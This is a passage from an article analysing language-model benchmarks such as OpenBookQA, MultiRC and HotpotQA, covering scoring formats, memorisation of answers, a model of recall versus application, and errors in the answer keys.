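Here P(a | q) is the probability of option a after the question, and P(a | u) is its probability after the bare prompt "Answer:". The difference measures how much the question raises the option's probability, so an option gains nothing from being a common phrase. Scored this way with five worked examples, Llama 2 7B reached 57.8%. The newer and stronger Llama 3.1 8B reached 48.9% on Lee and colleagues' cloze test, also with five examples.

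Papers often report scores without stating choices such as the answer format. Gu and colleagues found two published scores for Llama 3 8B on ARC's harder science questions, 60.2% with cloze scoring and 78.6% with lettered answers. Both used 25 worked examples.

### Where the benchmarks are still in use

OpenBookQA is still useful for comparing small models and models in the middle of training, which often can't use the lettered format yet. Gu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, on MMLU's college-subject questions throughout its training. Its scores in the lettered format stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, but its cloze scores were informative from early on.

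They therefore recommend testing each model in both formats and keeping the higher score. OpenBookQA scores measured this way ranged from 40.4% for Pythia 1B to 93.4% for Llama 3 70B. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later OLMo generation, uses the same standard and its ten multiple-choice tasks, including OpenBookQA. Near 45%, the margin from the formula above is 4.4 points, so even in the range where the test separates models well, it can't reliably separate those with close scores.

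Leading laboratories seem to have mostly stopped reporting OpenBookQA scores. In June 2026 LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores, listed five models for OpenBookQA and 223 for GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE had the highest OpenBookQA score, 89.6%. LLM Reference's *OpenBookQA* listed eight models in November 2026, again with Phi-3.5-MoE first. Outside researchers still run newer models on the benchmark. The ten that Balepur and colleagues tested for *BenchMarker* averaged about 87% on OpenBookQA, but the models varied widely, with scores over all 12 of the study's datasets ranging from 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 88% for GPT-5.

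Recent results are even scarcer for MultiRC. According to CodeSOTA, active competition on SuperGLUE, which includes MultiRC, ended in 2022. PaLM 2's result from May 2023 is among the latest from a large laboratory.

### Recall and application

When Mihaylov and colleagues built OpenBookQA, they assumed that a program would need its book of science facts. BERT-Large did need facts, which raised its score from 60.4% to 92.0%. Mistral Small scores as well without any, presumably because its training text contained a lot of elementary science.

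So without the book, a question tests whether a model can recall the facts and also whether it can apply them. Suppose a model has the necessary facts for a share k of the questions and applies them correctly in a share a of those cases. On the rest it guesses, and is right with probability g. Its score is then

S = ka + (1 − ka)g

One score can't determine both k and a, but it can set a lower bound on each. If S is 0.945 and g is 0.25, ka is about 0.93, and since neither share can exceed 1, both must be at least about 0.93. Even if g is 0.5, roughly what the small networks of 2018 scored from the answer options alone, both must be at least 0.89. For the strongest models, then, it makes little difference whether OpenBookQA tests k or a, unless those models have memorized the answers or are using shortcuts that the formula leaves out.

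At lower scores, where the benchmark is still useful, the difference between lacking the facts and failing to apply them matters a lot. Let k be the share of questions for which the model has the facts, and a the share of those on which it applies them. A score of 45% gives a ka of about 0.27. The model could have the facts for about a quarter of the questions and always apply them, or have all the facts and apply them about a quarter of the time.

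Supplying the facts separates these cases because it brings k close to 1. For BERT-Large, a comes out at about 0.89, and k at about 0.53 when the model had to rely on its own knowledge, so its errors there came mostly from missing facts. The estimate of a is probably too high, since the second facts often mention the answer. The same calculation isn't possible for newer models on the leaderboard, because its top entries combine GPT-4 and Opus with retrieved text and neither model is listed on its own.

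MultiRC was supposed to avoid this problem by putting everything needed to answer in the paragraph. Without the paragraph, BERT-Large did only a little better than it would have by rejecting every option. But larger models have trained on far more text, and some MultiRC paragraphs cover well-known subjects, such as the plot of Hitchcock's *Strangers on a Train* and the life of the psychologist Albert Bandura. A model that learned the film's plot in training can name Guy and Bruno's intended victims without the paragraph. The leaderboard scores don't show how often this happens, because every system received the paragraph.

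Earlier work gives reason to suspect that models answer some questions from memory. Declerck and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Kaushik and Lipton, which found that several question-answering systems chose among the candidate answers using stored knowledge and did no reading. They also cite a test of BART, a language model, answering questions without any documents. On one question set, it got 76% right when the question had appeared in its training data, but under 2% when neither the question nor the answer had. Most of its score came from remembering particular answers rather than knowing the facts behind them.

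### Errors in the answer keys

When scores on a benchmark level off, usually at 90% to 95%, researchers tend to attribute the remaining errors to bad questions and move to a harder test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues checked whether bad questions were to blame. They gave several leading models random samples from 15 benchmarks, including 250 questions from HotpotQA, and read every question that at least one model got wrong.

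Reviewers removed 66 badly written questions from the HotpotQA sample and corrected the answers to six more. In reading comprehension sets, the most common problem was questions with too many right answers to list. Flaws in the benchmark caused 91% of the mistakes that models had made on the original sample. On the 184 remaining questions, OpenAI's o1 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes, and the weakest of the 24 model versions made ten.

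By this count, 29% of the sample had a problem, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points. The true share could be higher, because questions were not rechecked if every model gave the expected answer. A model can still score above 71%, since it can give the expected answer to an ambiguous question. But a gap of a few points between two good models on the original HotpotQA may only show which of them better guessed the question writer's preferences.

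MultiRC's answer key contradicts itself in places. In one question that Declerck and colleagues describe, about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" right and "The object's mass" wrong. Another question asks how old the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt was when he died. He was 81, but the key accepts "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" and rejects "81" and "80". Anyone who gives both versions of each number the same label will get exactly two of the four options wrong. For the year Bandura won an award, the key accepts both 2007, which follows from his age, and 2002, the year of an unrelated survey.

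The question about the planned murders has a different fault. It asks for two people, but the answer key accepts "Bruno's father" and "Guy's wife" as separate answers. MultiRC's creators had required correct options to be complete. Declerck and colleagues call such cases very frequent and think they may have lowered the human score. A program trained on thousands of MultiRC questions can learn that the key accepts partial answers, which a person following the instructions has no way to learn.

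They give no error rate for the answer key, but we can estimate how errors in it would affect scores. Suppose the key were wrong for 10% of the options it marks right and 10% of those it marks wrong. With 44% of the options marked right, as in SuperGLUE's test set, a reader who judged every option correctly would get an F1a of about 89. The best systems have scored about that since 2021. They may have reached the limit set by errors in the key, or they may still be making mistakes of their own, and we can't tell which from the scores.

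Cleaner data can also change how models compare with people. For GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, Nangia and Bowman kept only the examples on which all five annotators agreed. People's lead over models grew by more than three points on average, and on some tasks the models scored lower on these examples than on the full test.

OpenBookQA's answer key is probably more reliable, because at least four of five workers had to agree with each answer. The ten models in *BenchMarker* did better on questions with fewer than two writing errors, but there are only about 50 such questions, so the difference could easily be chance.

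OpenBookQA relies on common knowledge, which varies from person to person. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) cites audits of other commonsense benchmarks in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the answers. The system that scored 97% on OpenBookQA missed about 15 questions, and a reasonable person might have agreed with its answers to some of them.
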